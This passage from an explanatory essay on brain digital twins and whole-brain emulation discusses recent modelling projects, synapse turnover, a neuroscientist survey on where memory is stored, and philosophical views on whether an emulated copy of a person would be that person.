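Researchers can now build simpler digital twins of brains in large numbers. Zhang (2026) reports in *近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建* ("Nearly 7,000 'digital twin brains' built") that a team modeled the brains of 6,986 people aged 18 to 100 from 16 countries. Each model has 90 regions, and the team tuned it to the person's resting brain scan. The models of people with dementia differed from those of healthy people in several features, including the balance between excitation and inhibition. The team has not yet tested whether a model can predict how the person's brain will change, which would make it useful to that person.

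These twins contain very little of what distinguishes one mind from another. Even if the 90 regions covered only the cortex, each would represent about 180 million neurons on average. Marta's twin might show where a seizure would spread, but it would not contain her memories of her brother.

Most of these models are also not updated as the person's brain changes. *From Brain Models to Executable Digital Twins* (Muzy, 2026) reserves the term "brain digital twin" for a model that new measurements keep updating, and notes that researchers usually fit their models once, offline. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) sets a higher standard, requiring a recreation of a single brain that can learn and adapt as the original does.

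### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

In November 2026, Stanford University launched a project to collect far more data from far fewer people. Its researchers plan to record about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is about 140 hours per person, compared with 1.5 to 6 hours per child in Demeter and colleagues' precision mapping.

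The team will scan participants with a powerful MRI machine, which will locate brain activity to within about a millimetre, and a helmet of magnetic sensors, which will time it to within a millisecond. Neither scanner can both locate and time activity well, as Chan (2026) explains in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*. In the first of ten rounds of experiments, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. In early November the team was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit participants.

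Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) hypothesizes that a model forced to match both kinds of recording and people's behaviour will reveal brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can measure. It suggests that the result could rival recordings from inside the skull. This could work for patterns that people share, because a detail too faint to see in one brain may become clear in data from a hundred. It is much less likely to work for details unique to Marta's brain, because many arrangements of her synapses would produce the same scans.

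The plan is to train one model across many people, so despite the headline, it would not be a twin of any particular person and is closer to the goal of replicating typical human cognition. Even if the model achieved that, it might not explain much. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain responses will help them understand the brain, much as psychologists disagree about Centaur.

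### How exact must a copy be?

Marta's brain gains and loses synapses all the time. If she is still herself after a month of these changes, a copy of her brain with the same number of differences might be close enough.

Nobody can watch synapses form and disappear in a living person, but researchers have watched dendritic spines in mice. Grutzendler, Kasthuri and Gan (2002) found that about 96% of spines in the visual cortex of adult mice were still there a month later. Trachtenberg and colleagues (2002) found that only about half lasted that long in a different area of cortex. The two studies also used different surgical methods, and surgery can itself disturb spines. Spines seem to turn over faster in the hippocampus, where Attardo, Fitzgerald and Schnitzer (2015) estimated that they last one to two weeks on average. If the average is ten days and every spine is equally likely to vanish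 on any day, about 5% will survive for 30 days (e⁻³).

By this yardstick, the acceptable error rate for a copy of the cortex would be somewhere between 4% and 50% of synapses. Even 4% may be too high, because the spines that vanish in a living brain tend to be small, and the remaining synapses can adjust to the loss. Errors in a map could also fall on strong synapses, with nothing to compensate for them. The experiment that disrupted a motor skill in mice also suggests that it matters which synapses are wrong, as well as how many.

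A perfect map of synapses might also miss some memories. Johansson and colleagues (2014) studied Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, in ferrets. They repeatedly stimulated the fibres leading to a cell, then sent a second signal after a fixed delay. The cell learned to pause its firing at about the time the second signal was due, even though the stimulation had no pattern that could have indicated the time. Blocking inhibition from other cells did not remove the pause. The cell itself apparently stored the delay, perhaps in its molecules. This is a simple kind of learning, and it doesn't show that memories of events are stored in the same way, but an emulation built only from synapses would lose the learned delay.

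Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists on how the brain maintains long-term memories in *What are memories made of?* About 70% agreed that it does so mainly through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of their synapses. The respondents did not agree on which physical features matter or how fine a scale a copy would need to capture.

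The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that someone could extract any long-term memories from a static snapshot of a brain's structure. The median was about the same for the chance that a preserved brain could in theory provide enough information to emulate it. These estimates are compatible with the 70% figure, because a synapse's strength may matter for memory and still be impossible to read accurately from dead tissue.

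If the 312 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 70% would be about five percentage points. But people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply, and the survey's authors have ties to brain preservation. The median forecasts for the first successful emulation were about 2045 for *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The respondents made these guesses before the AI advances of 2026, which could speed up the work.

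### Would the copy be Marta?

Suppose an emulation of Marta's brain passes every test. It remembers her brother's unpaid loan, refuses to give him another, and says that it is Marta. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be Marta.

On the psychological-continuity view, which goes back to John Locke, a person remains the same person over time through a chain of memories, intentions and character traits. Marta at 50 is the same person as Marta at 10 because each day's mental life grew out of the previous day's, even if she has forgotten most of her childhood. A copy whose memories and character come from hers in the right way continues the chain, even if it is made of silicon.

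Anyone with the file could run it twice, which makes it hard to say whether a copy would be Marta. Both copies would have an equal claim to be her, but they could not both be her, since they would be two people who might live in different cities and come to disagree. It also seems odd to conclude that neither is Marta, because then running a second copy in another building could stop the first from being her. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit accepted that neither would be the same person as the original, but argued that this should not trouble her, because what matters in survival is psychological connection, and she would have that with both.

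Critics reply that the view ignores the body. Bernard Williams (1970) imagined being told that he would be tortured tomorrow, but that someone would first replace his memories with another person's. He thought he would still have reason to be afraid, which suggests he expected to be the one in pain. Eric Olson argues in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each of us is a living organism. An organism can survive the loss of its memories, as some patients do, but it can't move into a computer. If Olson is right, Marta died before the imaging began, and the emulation is someone or something else that remembers her life.

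Accuracy matters on the psychological view in a way it does not on Olson's. Parfit held that psychological connections come in degrees, and an emulation that filled in missing cell properties with data from other people might keep some of its connections to Marta and lose others. It might remember the loan perfectly but have an average person's temper, and so lend her brother the money.
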